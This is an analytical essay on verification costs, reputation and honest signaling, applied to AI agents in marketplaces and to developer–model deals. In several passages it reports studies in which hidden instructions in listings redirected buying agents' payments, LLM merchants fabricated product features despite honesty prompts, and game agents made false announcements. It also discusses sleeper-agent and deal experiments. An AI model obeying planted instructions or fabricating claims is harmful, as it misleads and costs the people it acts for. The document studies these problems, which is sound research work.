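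The platform's commitment to checking is harder to keep than to make, because once nobody lies, every check finds nothing and the platform can save money by quietly stopping. If merchants expect this, they will start lying again. The platform could make its promise more credible by paying an outside auditor for a fixed number of checks and publishing the results.

Even without a commitment, a platform has more reason to check than any one customer, because one test can protect everyone who reads the listing. If a hundred buyers would rely on the same claim, the test is worth its cost even if only one claim in two thousand is false. This assumes the platform cares about its customers' losses, which it may not if it earns a commission on every sale.

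### Animals that settle for cheaper signals

The biologists Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, argued that receivers' costs limit honesty in animals too. Theories of costly signaling had concentrated on the sender's costs. But a red deer stag that challenges a rival can learn the rival's strength only by drawing him into a long roaring contest, which may exhaust them both. Female sage grouse prefer males that display regularly over several days, which is hard for a weak male to fake, but the females have to spend time at the display ground to assess the males.

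Dawkins and Guilford conclude that signalers and receivers often both do better with signals that take less effort but are less reliable, which they call conventional signals. Plumage badges, such as a sparrow's black bib, are an example. Receivers usually trust a badge but occasionally test it by starting a fight, which Dawkins and Guilford call probing. Probing benefits receivers more when cheats are common, so some cheating can persist indefinitely.

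They argue that the amount of lying depends on how much more a full assessment costs than reading the badge, and on how much a receiver gains from that assessment. This is essentially *c*/*h*. One study they cite supports the second part. Birds were more likely to defer to badges when food was scattered than when it was concentrated and more worth fighting over.

Dawkins and Guilford expect dishonest signals to be widespread, which seems to contradict Maynard-Smith and Harper's view that most animal signals are reliable. Part of the disagreement is about the word "honest". Dawkins and Guilford don't call a signal honest merely because it is worth attending to on average, since that would include systems full of cheats. Their argument is also weaker for signals that take a lot of resources to produce but are easy to assess, such as large antlers.

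An animal can also avoid assessing the same rival repeatedly by remembering the first result. Hens fight when they first meet and then keep to the resulting pecking order. Stags cannot rely on memory, because they lose condition quickly during the mating season and last week's winner may be weak today. A buying agent that has tested a selling agent once may likewise be unable to rely on the result, since the seller's owner can replace the underlying model overnight.

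### Is checking falling behind?

In *c*/*h*, it makes no difference how cheaply a merchant can write a claim. Many economists and scientists nevertheless worry that AI makes claims cheap to produce while checking them stays expensive. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this difference. They write the cost of automating a task as

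complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge),

and the cost of verifying the result as

expert's wage × time until the truth comes out / expert's experience.

Doubling computing power halves the first cost and leaves the second unchanged. More experienced experts check faster, but this may not make checks cheaper if their wages rise more than their speed. For example, an expert who works four times as fast and charges eight times as much per hour doubles the cost of a check. Catalini and colleagues predict a growing number of tasks that AI can do cheaply but nobody can afford to verify. They expect firms to use AI for these tasks anyway unless the firms have to pay for any harm that results.

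Making claims easier to produce can increase lying if the capacity to check them is fixed. Suppose a platform has staff to check 20 listings a day. With 95 listings, it checks 21%, which is enough to deter lying. If AI agents post 1,000 listings, it checks only 2% and would have to raise the penalty from 40 to more than 490 to deter lying. The higher volume would cause this problem even if each check cost the same as before.

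Something similar is happening in scientific publishing. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that AI has made papers much easier to write without making them much easier to check. In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv began requiring computer science survey articles to pass peer review elsewhere before it would post them. But reviewers are using AI too. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference.

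AI may also make checking cheaper. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of an AI check falls as computing power grows. But they caution that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, so that both make the same mistakes and the check creates false confidence.

The inspection game suggests that a cheap, inaccurate check can deter more lying than an expensive, accurate one. Suppose a human check costs 3 and catches 80% of lies, while an AI check costs 0.01 and catches only 30%. Suppose also that both reject 5% of true claims, and that each of these mistakes costs 10. At equilibrium, 21% of claims are false when buyers use human checks and 8% when they use AI checks. Buyers have to run the AI check on two thirds of claims, but they can easily afford to at that price. The advantage disappears if merchants can practice against a copy of the checker and learn which lies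 it misses, until it catches fewer than a fifth of their lies.

Ma gives two reasons why better AI checkers may not be enough. People who benefit from plausible papers can keep using unreliable tools, however good the best ones become. And a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a checker has to examine each one separately. The second reason seems weaker, because a journal can run many copies of a checker at once. Its strength depends on how well the checkers work. Ma cites tests in which automated systems missed most serious errors in manuscripts or judged reproducibility poorly, though such results can quickly become outdated.

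The other main objection is that some results are much easier to check than to produce. Catalini and colleagues accept this, giving mathematical proofs and protein structures as examples. They also classify any check that a machine can measure, such as whether code passes a test, as part of production, which leaves only work that still requires human judgment under "verification". So it is partly true by definition that verification, in their sense, does not get cheaper with computing power. Their theory is more useful as an account of which checks will remain expensive than as evidence that checking in general is falling behind.

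### What makes a claim checkable

| Claim | How a buyer can check it | Effect of cheaper AI |
|---|---|---|
| This proof is correct | Run a proof-checking program | Makes it easier to write proofs in a form the program can read |
| This code does what you asked | Run tests | Provides more tests, but also code written only to pass them |
| The battery lasts thirty hours | Run the headphones until they stop | Little, because the test still takes thirty hours |
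| I cannot sell for less than $80 | No direct check | None |

A formal proof is close to the ideal case. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) studies systems in which AI generates candidate discoveries, a checker accepts some of them, and the accepted ones are used for further training. Programs that check formal proofs accept almost no invalid ones, but the buyer still has to check that the formal statement means what she thinks it means.

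Avestimehr and colleagues describe a "contamination trap" for less reliable checkers, in which a false-acceptance rate that was safe early on can become unsafe as valid discoveries get rarer. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of valid discoveries and 1% of invalid ones. If one candidate in ten is valid, about 91% of what the checker accepts is valid. Once the easy discoveries have run out and only one candidate in 200 is valid, that figure drops to 32%, even though the checker's error rates have not changed.

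The candidates in this model don't try to pass, so the result is more about error than deception. But the same arithmetic applies to a buyer looking for something rare. If almost no merchant sells headphones with a thirty-hour battery for $20, most of the listings that pass her checks will be false, even if each check is quite accurate.

Senders can sometimes make their own claims easier to check. Ma proposes that scientists publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper, which would list its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and show how they connect. The author would do this work once, and every reader would save the time of reconstructing the argument from prose. A merchant could likewise publish the raw log of a battery test. The log could be false, but a buyer could check it for inconsistencies or repeat one part of the test.

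This doesn't help with facts that only the seller can know, such as the lowest price it would accept. The buyer can watch what the seller does when she walks away, but a seller that expects this can let her leave once or twice to protect its reputation for firmness. Deposits don't help either. The inspection game has no equilibrium in which the buyer checks these claims, and the limits on cheap talk apply.

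### Proving which model produced an answer

Likewise, until recently only the seller could know which model was behind an AI service, so a merchant could win a buyer's trust with one agent and then switch to another. Catalini and colleagues argue that cryptographic records of how an output was produced could make sellers' claims about their models affordable to check, and that outputs with credible records would sell for more.

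Some of these methods require the buyer to trust somebody. A signed log shows that the provider vouches for the record and that nobody has altered it since, but the provider could have written a false one. With hardware attestation, a chip reports which software it is running, so the buyer has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. A cryptographic proof of the computation requires less trust. The provider publishes a short code that commits it to the model's parameters without revealing them. It then proves mathematically that those parameters, applied to the buyer's input, produce the output she received.

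Such a proof is generally quick to check, but producing it takes much more computation than running the model. A buyer can use the inspection game to decide whether the proof is worth its price. Suppose her only other way to identify the model costs 5 per answer, so that she loses an average of 5 per answer at equilibrium. She would then gain from a proof of every answer if each proof added less than 5 to the price.

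The buyer could also ask for proofs of a random sample of answers. If asking for proof of 21% of answers deters the provider from switching models, each proof could cost nearly 24 and still be worthwhile. The provider would have to record every answer before learning which ones the buyer would pick, and she would have to treat a missing proof as a lie.

Like a signature, such a proof doesn't show that the battery claim is true. Unless the proof also covers the model's instructions, the model's owner could have put "thirty hours" in them.

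### Buyers that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, suggests that AI buyers often check offers no more than people do, although they can compare them with very little effort. In the simulation, AI agents acting for customers searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. A customer benefited only if the purchase included every item and amenity she wanted, and benefited more if the price was lower.

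Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found, however many there were. They also did worse with more options. In a market of 100 customers and 300 restaurants, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 lowered customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more businesses as the number of results grew, but its choices did not improve.

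The price of sending a message is therefore a poor measure of these agents' verification costs. Each conversation gives the agent more to keep track of, and *Magentic Marketplace* suggests that this, together with a tendency to accept early offers, leads to worse choices. In the inspection game, such mistakes are part of *c*, so *c* could be high even for an agent that can send a thousand messages for a few cents.

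The agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1, the least biased in one test, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. This bias may not have harmed the customers in that test if the offers were equally good. But an agent that buys before a second offer arrives never compares the two, so a merchant who replies quickly is unlikely to lose the sale to a more honest rival who replies slowly.

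The experimenters also let some businesses add manipulative text to their descriptions, such as invented awards, fabricated reviews or hidden instructions to the buying agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business.

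An agent here could resist lies without detecting them, because awards and reviews had no effect on a customer's benefit and could safely be ignored whether they were true or false. A false claim about battery life is harder to deal with, because the buyer needs the information. The market was also static, so merchants could not learn which claims worked and buyers could not learn which merchants had misled them. The experiment therefore doesn't show what rate of lying such a market would settle at.

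### Receivers who can simply refuse

A buying agent usually has to buy from someone, but other receivers can turn everyone away, such as maintainers of open-source software deciding whether to accept code from strangers. An AI agent can write a plausible contribution in minutes and praise it from several accounts that look like different people. These endorsements take almost no effort to produce, and five from the same source provide no more evidence than one.

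Suppose a useful contribution is worth 10 to the maintainer and a hidden back door would cost 10,000. Accepting code unread then makes sense only if fewer than one contribution in 1,001 is malicious. If a careful review costs 15, reviewing isn't worthwhile either, because it costs more than a useful contribution is worth. So unless malicious contributions are rarer than one in 1,001, the maintainer's best policy is to refuse contributions from strangers, even if nearly all of them are honest.

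This protects the project from deception, but it also turns away honest contributors, who may have no easy way to show that they are honest. Automated tests help only in part, because they can show that the code works but not that it does nothing else. A contributor who splits the work into small, well-explained changes may do better. If each change is worth 2 and takes 1 to review thoroughly, the maintainer gains by reviewing it.

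## Reputation and penalties for lying

A maintainer who lacks the resources to review a stranger's code may still accept code from someone whose earlier contributions proved sound, because that person has a good record to lose. The prospect of a later loss can keep a signal honest, just as having to give something up to send it can. This works only if receivers notice the lie, connect it to an identity that the sender will keep using, and withdraw business worth more to the sender than the lie gained.

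Let *v* be what a merchant earns from an honest sale, *g* what a false claim adds to that, *d* the chance that buyers find out, and *δ* the chance that each sale leads to another. If buyers abandon any merchant they catch, honesty pays when

*g* < *d* × *v* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*).

The last fraction is the number of further sales an honest merchant can expect. At *δ* = 0.95 it is 19, so if each sale earns 2, the merchant's future business is worth 38. If buyers discover half of all lies, a false claim that adds 10 is unprofitable, because it costs 19 on average. If they discover only a quarter, it costs 9.5 and lying is profitable. Lying is also profitable for a merchant that is likely to leave the market soon. At *δ* = 0.9, its future business is worth only 18, so even if buyers discover half of all lies, a false claim costs only 9 on average.

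Unlike the buyer in the inspection game, a buyer here doesn't have to pay for a check, because she will discover the lie when the headphones run down. But most people buy headphones only every few years, so losing one deceived customer hardly matters to the merchant. The lie hurts the merchant much only if other buyers hear about it. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, describes gossip as the usual way this happens among people. Gossip spreads word of a lie far beyond those who witnessed it, so a single conversation can affect a speaker's standing with a whole community. Customer reviews spread word about merchants in much the same way.

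### Free new names

If buyers treat new accounts no worse than old ones, these losses do not deter a merchant that can replace its account for free. *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that a good deal of cooperation can still survive on the internet if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players, which a liar who changes names would have to accept again.

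These dues can be large. In the example where buyers discover half of all lies, the dues must slightly exceed 20 to outweigh a gain of 10. An honest newcomer expects to make about twenty sales, worth 40 in total, so it gives up more than half of its expected earnings only because buyers cannot tell it from a liar with a new name.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than dues-paying does in a large population whose members meet at random, have finite lives, can change identity and occasionally make mistakes. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, goes through the alternatives. Trusting newcomers until they misbehave encourages them to misbehave and change names. Forbidding anonymity sacrifices privacy, which some communities need to function. The slides also cover charging for identifiers and having players commit to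 one. A fee still burdens honest newcomers, though someone receives the money. A commitment could spare them the dues, but someone would have to ensure that nobody gets a second identifier.

### Where lying costs less

Marsili attributes online misinformation partly to the weakening of these social penalties. Reposting a rumor takes one click, and the person who does it can later say that a repost is not an endorsement. Operators of fake news sites can run many of them under separate identities. One network had more than 400 sites that seemed independent, so the others could keep operating after one was exposed. Anonymous sources have no reputation to lose. Pseudonymous sources can build one, but if it goes bad, it need not follow them to another platform or into their offline lives.

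Other features of the internet make lying riskier. A post that reaches thousands of people has thousands of potential critics, and readers can find it through a search years later. Both raise *d*. Some senders also choose to be accountable because it makes them more believable. On 4chan, a mostly anonymous forum, some users adopt codes that link their posts to one another. Marsili attributes Wikipedia's reliability, despite its many anonymous contributors, to strong community oversight and incentives for reliable contributions.

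People can gain reputation by spreading falsehoods. In a group that believes the earth is flat, a person who posts "proof" of this gains standing, because members judge posts by whether they fit what they already believe.

Marsili acknowledges that much of this is conjecture. One piece of evidence is that misinformation on Twitter fell noticeably after the company removed 70,000 accounts with a record of spreading it, following the Capitol riot in January 2021. However, the study that found this could not fully separate the effect of the removals from that of the riot.

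### What an AI agent's record is a record of

Marsili places language models largely outside this system of reputation because concern for social standing plays no direct role in what they write. Their developers do have reputations, which they presumably consider when designing the models.

A person's reputation helps others predict what she will do, and the prospect of losing it gives her a reason to behave well. An AI agent's reputation may do one without the other, because the parameters and instructions that determine the agent's behavior may be separate from whoever loses money when customers leave. Forethought, a research organization, notes in *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) that it is unclear what should count as one individual. It could be a model's parameters, a running copy with a particular prompt, or a larger system made of many copies.

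| What the record follows | When it predicts badly | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | When merchants give the same model different instructions | The developer and every merchant that uses the model |
| One running copy | When the owner edits its instructions or notes | Nobody, if the owner can simply discard it |
| The account | When the owner replaces the model behind it | The owner, up to the price of a new account |
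| The owner | When the owner runs several very different agents | The owner |

A record of the owner is the best deterrent, but it may reveal little about a particular agent. If updating an agent erases the record, the owner can escape a bad reputation as easily as by registering under a new name. But a record that carries over unchanged may describe a model the owner has since replaced. A marketplace could keep the owner's past penalties in force and show buyers when the model last changed.

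Current proposals for agent identification tend to combine several of these records. Some would give each running agent an identifier that links to information about its model, its operator and any past incidents. Others would have the agent present a signed credential showing whom it acts for and what it is permitted to do. Either would help buyers connect a lie to an owner, but an owner who can register a new company for every agent can still change names easily. The issuer also has to check who is applying. Marsili recounts that impostors posing as companies and politicians multiplied when X (formerly Twitter) began selling verification.

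### A penalty based on complaints

Even when sellers have lasting identities, a marketplace may never learn which of their claims were false. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this situation and tested it in a simulated market built from the catalogs of 3,350 real brands. Language models played the merchants. Each saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. The researchers measured fabrication as the share of a merchant's added attributes that its product did not have.

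Yang and colleagues first tested whether asking for honesty was enough. Under competitive pressure, merchants told to list only genuine attributes still had fabrication rates of 63 to 80%. However, the pressure came from the prompt and was heavy. One version made beating competitors the merchant's only objective. The other ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily take to include the honesty instruction. Of the six wordings they tried, only a warning about complaints and penalties made a substantial difference, and only for two of the four models.

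Fabrication also swayed the language models that acted as buyers. When they had to choose between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, they chose the false listing at least 80% of the time.

The marketplace sees only how many customers complain. After each round, it lowers a merchant's reputation by

*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *r* is the merchant's current reputation, from 0 to 1, and *D* is its complaint rate. Reputation otherwise recovers gradually, and merchants with lower reputations sell less. The number *c* sets how severe the penalty is overall.

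Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so the marketplace counts only complaints above a **tolerance, *τ***. If 5% of them do, and the marketplace allows half as many again, *τ* is 7.5%, the value used in the study. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty with no tolerance and 96% under three established methods of tracking reputation.

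To set *τ* without knowing who is honest, the marketplace takes the merchants with the fewest complaints and assumes those complaints are mistaken. Yang and colleagues point out that this works only while nearly honest merchants are the largest group. In a market full of merchants like those in their first test, the marketplace could easily mistake a moderate amount of lying for honesty.

The weight *λ* makes the penalty rise with a merchant's reputation. Customers examine a trusted merchant's claims less closely, so fewer of those it misleads will complain. A flat penalty would therefore punish the same lie less when a trusted merchant told it, even though trusted merchants reach more buyers and can do more harm. The study sets *λ* at about 3.6, assuming that customers misled by a merchant with no reputation are 4.6 times as likely to complain as those misled by a merchant with a perfect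 one. Each complaint above the tolerance then counts 4.6 times as much against a merchant with a perfect reputation as against one with none. The marketplace has to guess this ratio because it never finds out who was misled.

### When complaints stop working

A merchant can fabricate a little and stay within the tolerance. If a share *q* of misled customers complain, along with 5% of satisfied ones, a merchant can mislead a share of its customers of up to

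0.025 / (*q* − 0.05)

without any penalty.

| Misled customers who complain | Customers a merchant can mislead without penalty |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 7.5% | 100% |

When *q*, the share of misled customers who complain, is 7.5%, the penalty no longer separates liars from honest merchants, because even a merchant that misleads every customer stays within the tolerance. Its complaint rate is still slightly above an honest merchant's 5%, so a long enough record could expose it. If *q* falls to 5%, misled and satisfied customers complain equally often, and no amount of complaint data can distinguish liars from honest merchants.

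Yang and colleagues estimate that a perfectly calculating merchant could mislead only about 2.3% of customers without a penalty. They seem to assume that nearly all misled customers complain, which is hard to reconcile with their own value for *λ*. If customers misled by a top-rated merchant are 4.6 times less likely to complain than those misled by the lowest-rated one, at most 22% of the first group complain. By the formula above, a top-rated merchant could then mislead about 15% of its customers without a penalty. The heavier penalty for trusted merchants doesn't change this, because it multiplies only the complaints above the tolerance.

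Yang and colleagues explained the tolerance to the models and told them to stay just inside it, but the models lied too much. Between 47 and 77% of what they added was false, and their reputations collapsed. All four models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) date from 2025 or earlier, though, and newer ones might well be better at finding the limit.

### Did the penalty make merchants honest?

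In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues had 30 merchants revise their listings over six rounds and compared four conditions. They prompted the merchants to maximize long-run sales and told them that sales depended on reputation. They did not ask the merchants to be honest or tell them that false claims would lower their reputation.

| Condition | Penalty | Note added to the prompt | Fabrication |
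|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | None | High in the models most prone to it |
| B | No | A general suggestion to review how it writes listings | Within 4 percentage points of A |
| C | Yes | The same general suggestion | About the same as B |
| D | Yes | A statement that reputation and sales fell after its last change, with an instruction to reverse that change | 17 to 62 points lower than B |

The comparison between B and C isolates the penalty, and the penalty alone hardly changed what merchants wrote. They could see their ratings and sales drop, but they kept making false claims. Fabrication fell only when the note in condition D directed their attention to the loss. (The figures for D are for a version of the note that stayed in the prompt after the first loss. With a note that appeared only in rounds after a loss, merchants went back to fabricating once their reputations recovered.)

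Yang and colleagues call the result self-interested honesty rather than obedience, but the experiment can't separate the two. The note never mentions honesty and appears only after a real loss, but it identifies the last change as the cause and includes an instruction to undo it. This leaves the merchant less to work out for itself, and a merchant that simply follows instructions would also become more honest. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a condition with the note but no penalty. They deliberately left this out because merchants without a penalty never lost reputation, so the note would have been false.

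Another comparison suggests that the instruction mattered. Some merchants saw a reminder in every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer sales. Their written reasoning often linked a loss to their own false claims, but about half of what they added was still false. With the note from condition D, fabrication fell to between 6 and 31%. Yang and colleagues conclude that merchants respond to penalties they have experienced but not to ones they have only read about. But the note also included an instruction about what to do next, which the reminder lacked.

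The penalty did not make agents more honest in this experiment, but it might if owners selected among agents. It reduced the sales of merchants that fabricated, so owners who tried several versions of an agent and kept the best-selling one might end up with a more honest agent, even if no agent worked out why its sales had fallen. The experiment ran for only six rounds and included no such selection. Merchants also kept the same identity throughout, and all false complaints were accidental. In a real market, a merchant might escape the penalty by changing its identity, and a rival might file false complaints deliberately.

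### Reputation among agents that threaten each other

Reputation might deter lying more when agents can see exactly who has kept their word than when they rely on customer complaints, which are slow and noisy. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which twenty agents run by GPT-5 mini built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbors, and drew on a shared natural resource. If the resource ran out, everyone lost. Each agent announced whether it would attack next turn, and whom. In some runs, agents also saw a summary of how often each neighbor's past announcements had matched its actions.

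With this record, the share of runs that ended in extinction fell from 13% to zero, and more of the shared resource survived. But the record did little to change how often agents' announcements differed from their actions, which was 44% of the time when the prompt did not mention lying and 65% when it allowed lying. It reduced only "backstabbing", in which an agent promises peace and then attacks. This was already rare, at about 0.4 to 2% of announcements.

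Most of the other false announcements were threats that an agent did not carry out, or attacks on a different target from the one it had named. An empty threat does a neighbor little harm, so neighbors may have had no reason to punish it. Some mismatches may not have been lies, because agents decided on their attacks a turn after announcing them and could have changed their minds. The result suggests that a record of who told the truth mainly discourages the lies that others care about, but backstabbing was so rare that the evidence is weak.

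Agents can also benefit from a record without anyone becoming more honest. If an agent knows which neighbors make empty threats, it can ignore them and spend less on defense. Bhandary and colleagues did not test whether this explains the lower extinction rate.

### Promises to AI systems

To see how the agents in this game would behave, Bhandary and colleagues falsely told them that using green energy would restore the shared resource. Researchers routinely deceive models in this way, putting them in invented situations to find out whether they will help with a crime or take an opportunity to seize power. These tests work less well if the models detect that the situation isn't real.

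This makes people unreliable senders from a model's point of view. *Being honest with AIs*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, explains why that might matter. A developer might one day want to offer a model something in return for revealing that its goals differ from the developer's, or for doing its best on a test of dangerous capabilities. If the model has goals of its own, such a deal could benefit both sides. But a model that has learned how often people test it could reasonably conclude that the offer is another test and that nobody will keep the promise.

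A model that would lose much more from a false offer than it would gain from a genuine one should accept only if nearly all such offers are genuine. Genuine offers are likely to be rare, so even a few realistic experiments with fake offers could make the genuine ones useless.

Redwood Research proposes three remedies.

Under a policy of not deceiving models about deals, developers would list the situations in which they might want a model to trust them, and would not lie in those situations or stage fake versions of them. They could still use most other deceptive tests. By this standard, Redwood Research criticizes an experiment with "sleeper agents" (models trained to hide harmful behavior) in which the researchers did not follow through on the deal even when the model confessed. It approves, with reservations, of a later experiment that offered Anthropic's model Claude a deal in return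 for revealing its disagreement with its training. The researchers kept their main promises to Claude, but the prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trained the model.

To use an **honesty string**, a developer would choose a sequence of characters and never lie to a model in a conversation where it appeared. The string resembles the cryptographic signatures that could protect agents from forged instructions, but a language model apparently cannot check a signature without outside tools, which the developer could tamper with. The developer would instead have to block the string from everyone else's messages.

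A developer could promise to compensate a model for any harm it suffered by helping, especially if somebody had deceived it. The model would then risk less by trusting offers. The promise would not help with a model that cared only about the next year, because the developer might not work out what it owed until much later.

Forethought turned these ideas into a draft policy that a company could adopt. Only a few designated people could use the "honesty tags". The company would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter. The company would also train its models to tell the real tags from similar strings, protect employees who reported violations, and keep the parameters of every model it had deployed so that it could compensate the models later.

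The draft allows false statements between the tags in two cases. They may appear in the text used for a model's initial training, since people will discuss the policy online and some of what they write will be wrong. Developers may also use them to test a model that has first been trained not to trust the tags. For each model, a company would therefore have to choose between being able to test it on every kind of input and being able to make it credible promises. Redwood Research expects few models to need both.

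One objection is that a promise is worth little unless somebody can enforce it. A cheated customer can sue a merchant, but as Forethought acknowledges, no law protects AI systems from fraud. Its draft policy is also far from a binding commitment. The company "intends" to compensate models if this would not significantly harm its other interests, and the draft does not specify how the company could change the policy or how strongly each part would bind it.

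Without a court to enforce it, a company's promise to a model has to depend on the company's reputation. A large AI company easily meets one condition for this, since it can't discard its name as a merchant discards an account. It also has future deals to lose if later models will be worth bargaining with, though it may care less about them in an emergency, when one successful lie could matter more than all of them. The weakest point is discovery, because the deceived model may never learn what happened, and its successors know mostly what the company has chosen to include in their training data. They would have to rely on whistleblowers, published reports and public discussion to find out.

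Under both proposals, public discussion might help make a company's policy credible to models. If a company announces its policy early, people will argue about it online for years, and a capable model might recognize that so much varied text is genuine. Breaking a public promise is also embarrassing, whatever models believe. A company could also sign a contract with an outside organization that required it to pay for each violation, which would give someone standing to sue. The model would still have to believe the contract existed, and it would probably learn of it from the company.

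## Rival senders who expose each other

Customers may complain too rarely for a marketplace to notice a false battery claim, but a competing merchant has a stronger motive to expose it. The competitor knows the product, can afford to test it, and gains sales if buyers learn the truth. Competition might therefore lead merchants to be honest, at least when rivals can prove what they say.

### Why silence is bad news

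A seller may reveal unfavorable facts even without a rival. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misstate them, for instance because the buyer can verify them. In equilibrium, he conceals nothing that matters to the buyer's decision. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument at about the same time.

Suppose headphones last between 10 and 30 hours, with every value equally likely, and each merchant has a test log that it can publish but not fake. If all merchants stayed silent, buyers would expect 20 hours, so every merchant whose headphones last longer than that would gain by publishing. Buyers would then expect only 15 hours from the silent merchants, so those with headphones that last longer than 15 would publish too. This continues until only merchants whose headphones last 10 hours have nothing to gain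 by publishing, and buyers take silence to mean 10 hours. Economists call this unraveling.

Unraveling stops early if publishing is expensive. Suppose each hour a buyer expects is worth $1 to the merchant, and publishing the log costs $4. Merchants below 18 hours stay silent, and buyers expect 14 hours from them. A merchant at exactly 18 hours gets $14 whether it publishes or not. Buyers may not know what publishing costs a particular merchant. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that this uncertainty can lead senders to systematically disclose unfavorable news.

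Buyers must also know that the merchant has a log. If some merchants never tested their headphones, a merchant with a poor result can stay silent and pass as one with no result. Milgrom assumes that buyers know the merchant has this information, but considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. If she can read only three of ten test results, the salesman shows her the best three, and she assumes the other seven are no better than the worst of these.

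All this depends on buyers being suspicious when a seller withholds information. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI companies can instead attract users by flattering them and seeming trustworthy, which gives the companies less reason to disclose anything users could check.

### Two sellers and a trusting buyer

Rivals can protect a buyer who is not suspicious. Suppose she believes any log she sees, draws no conclusion when a merchant withholds one, and assumes headphones last 20 hours if she has no information about them. Merchant A's headphones last 18 hours and merchant B's last 16, and each merchant has logs for both products. Neither wants to publish the log for its own headphones, but A gains by publishing the log for B's. The buyer then expects 20 hours from A's headphones and 16 from B's, so she buys from A.

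She still overestimates A's battery, but she has made the right choice. If she were about to make the wrong one, the merchant with the better product could win the sale by publishing both logs. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, show that sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even remove a decision maker's need for knowledge and sophistication. Without such opposition, competition does not generally protect an unsophisticated decision maker. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition for full revelation as a requirement that some sender wants the truth known, whatever it is.

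Two merchants do not always meet that requirement. If both products contain a battery that fails after a year, the buyer is better off keeping her money, but neither merchant gains by telling her so.

The argument also fails if the merchants cannot prove their claims. A can then say that B's headphones last 12 hours as easily as B can say that they last 16. The better merchant can still object to a wrong choice, but the worse one can object just as convincingly to the right choice, so the buyer learns only that they disagree.

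*Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2022) studies the case in between, where senders can lie but larger lies carry larger penalties. Two senders with opposed interests know the truth, for instance how much longer A's battery lasts than B's, and each reports a figure to a buyer. Some misreporting occurs in every equilibrium. The buyer could still always choose correctly, but only if her beliefs jumped in response to small changes in the reports, which Vaccari considers implausible.

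In the more plausible equilibria, each merchant sometimes tells the truth and sometimes lies. If both reports favor the same product, the buyer learns the true difference. If they favor different products, she knows that at least one merchant is lying and that the truth is somewhere in between. When the true difference is large enough, both merchants tell the truth, probably because a lie big enough to change her mind would cost more than the sale is worth.

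Vaccari applies this to courts. Hyun Song Shin had shown in 1998 that a trial between two opposing sides always informs a court better than a judge's own inquiry if the evidence is fully verifiable. When the parties can distort the evidence, the judge's inquiry may be better.

### Advisers whose biases cancel out

In these examples, rivals compete over a single sale. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user can get good advice from several AI systems when each has its own goals. In one example, a doctor consults medical models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's goals include both good outcomes for patients and prescriptions of its sponsor's drug.

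The main assumption is that the advisers' biases roughly cancel out. Let *u* be the user's payoff and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ the payoffs of the *k* advisers. There must be weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c*

is within *ε* of *u* for every choice the user could make and every possible state of the world. The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull of the advisers' payoffs. With two advisers, it is the line between them, and the user must be close to some point on it, though she may be far from both ends.

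Suppose half of the doctor's patients have a condition for which drug A is worth 0.7 and drug B 0.5, and the other half have a condition for which the values are reversed. Each company's adviser gets the patient's benefit plus 0.3 whenever the doctor prescribes its drug. The average of the two advisers' payoffs is the patient's benefit plus 0.15, whichever drug the doctor prescribes. The constant removes the 0.15, so *ε* is zero.

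Only the advisers can tell which of the two conditions a patient has. If both conceal it and the doctor gives everyone drug A, patients get 0.6 on average, A's adviser 0.9 and B's adviser 0.6. If B's adviser reveals the condition, patients get 0.7 and both advisers get 0.85. B's adviser therefore gains by telling the truth, while A's adviser loses.

The general proof uses the same idea. If one adviser switched to the most helpful way of answering, the user would do as well as she would with a fully aligned adviser. At equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching, so each one's payoff is already at least what it would be after the switch. The same is true of the weighted average of their payoffs, which closely tracks the user's own. In every equilibrium, she therefore gets within 2*ε* of what an aligned adviser would give her.

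This proof needs several further assumptions:

- All the advisers have the same information.
- A single aligned adviser could tell the user her best choice, and she would make that choice whichever adviser told her.
- Each adviser commits to a fixed way of answering, which the user knows before she asks.

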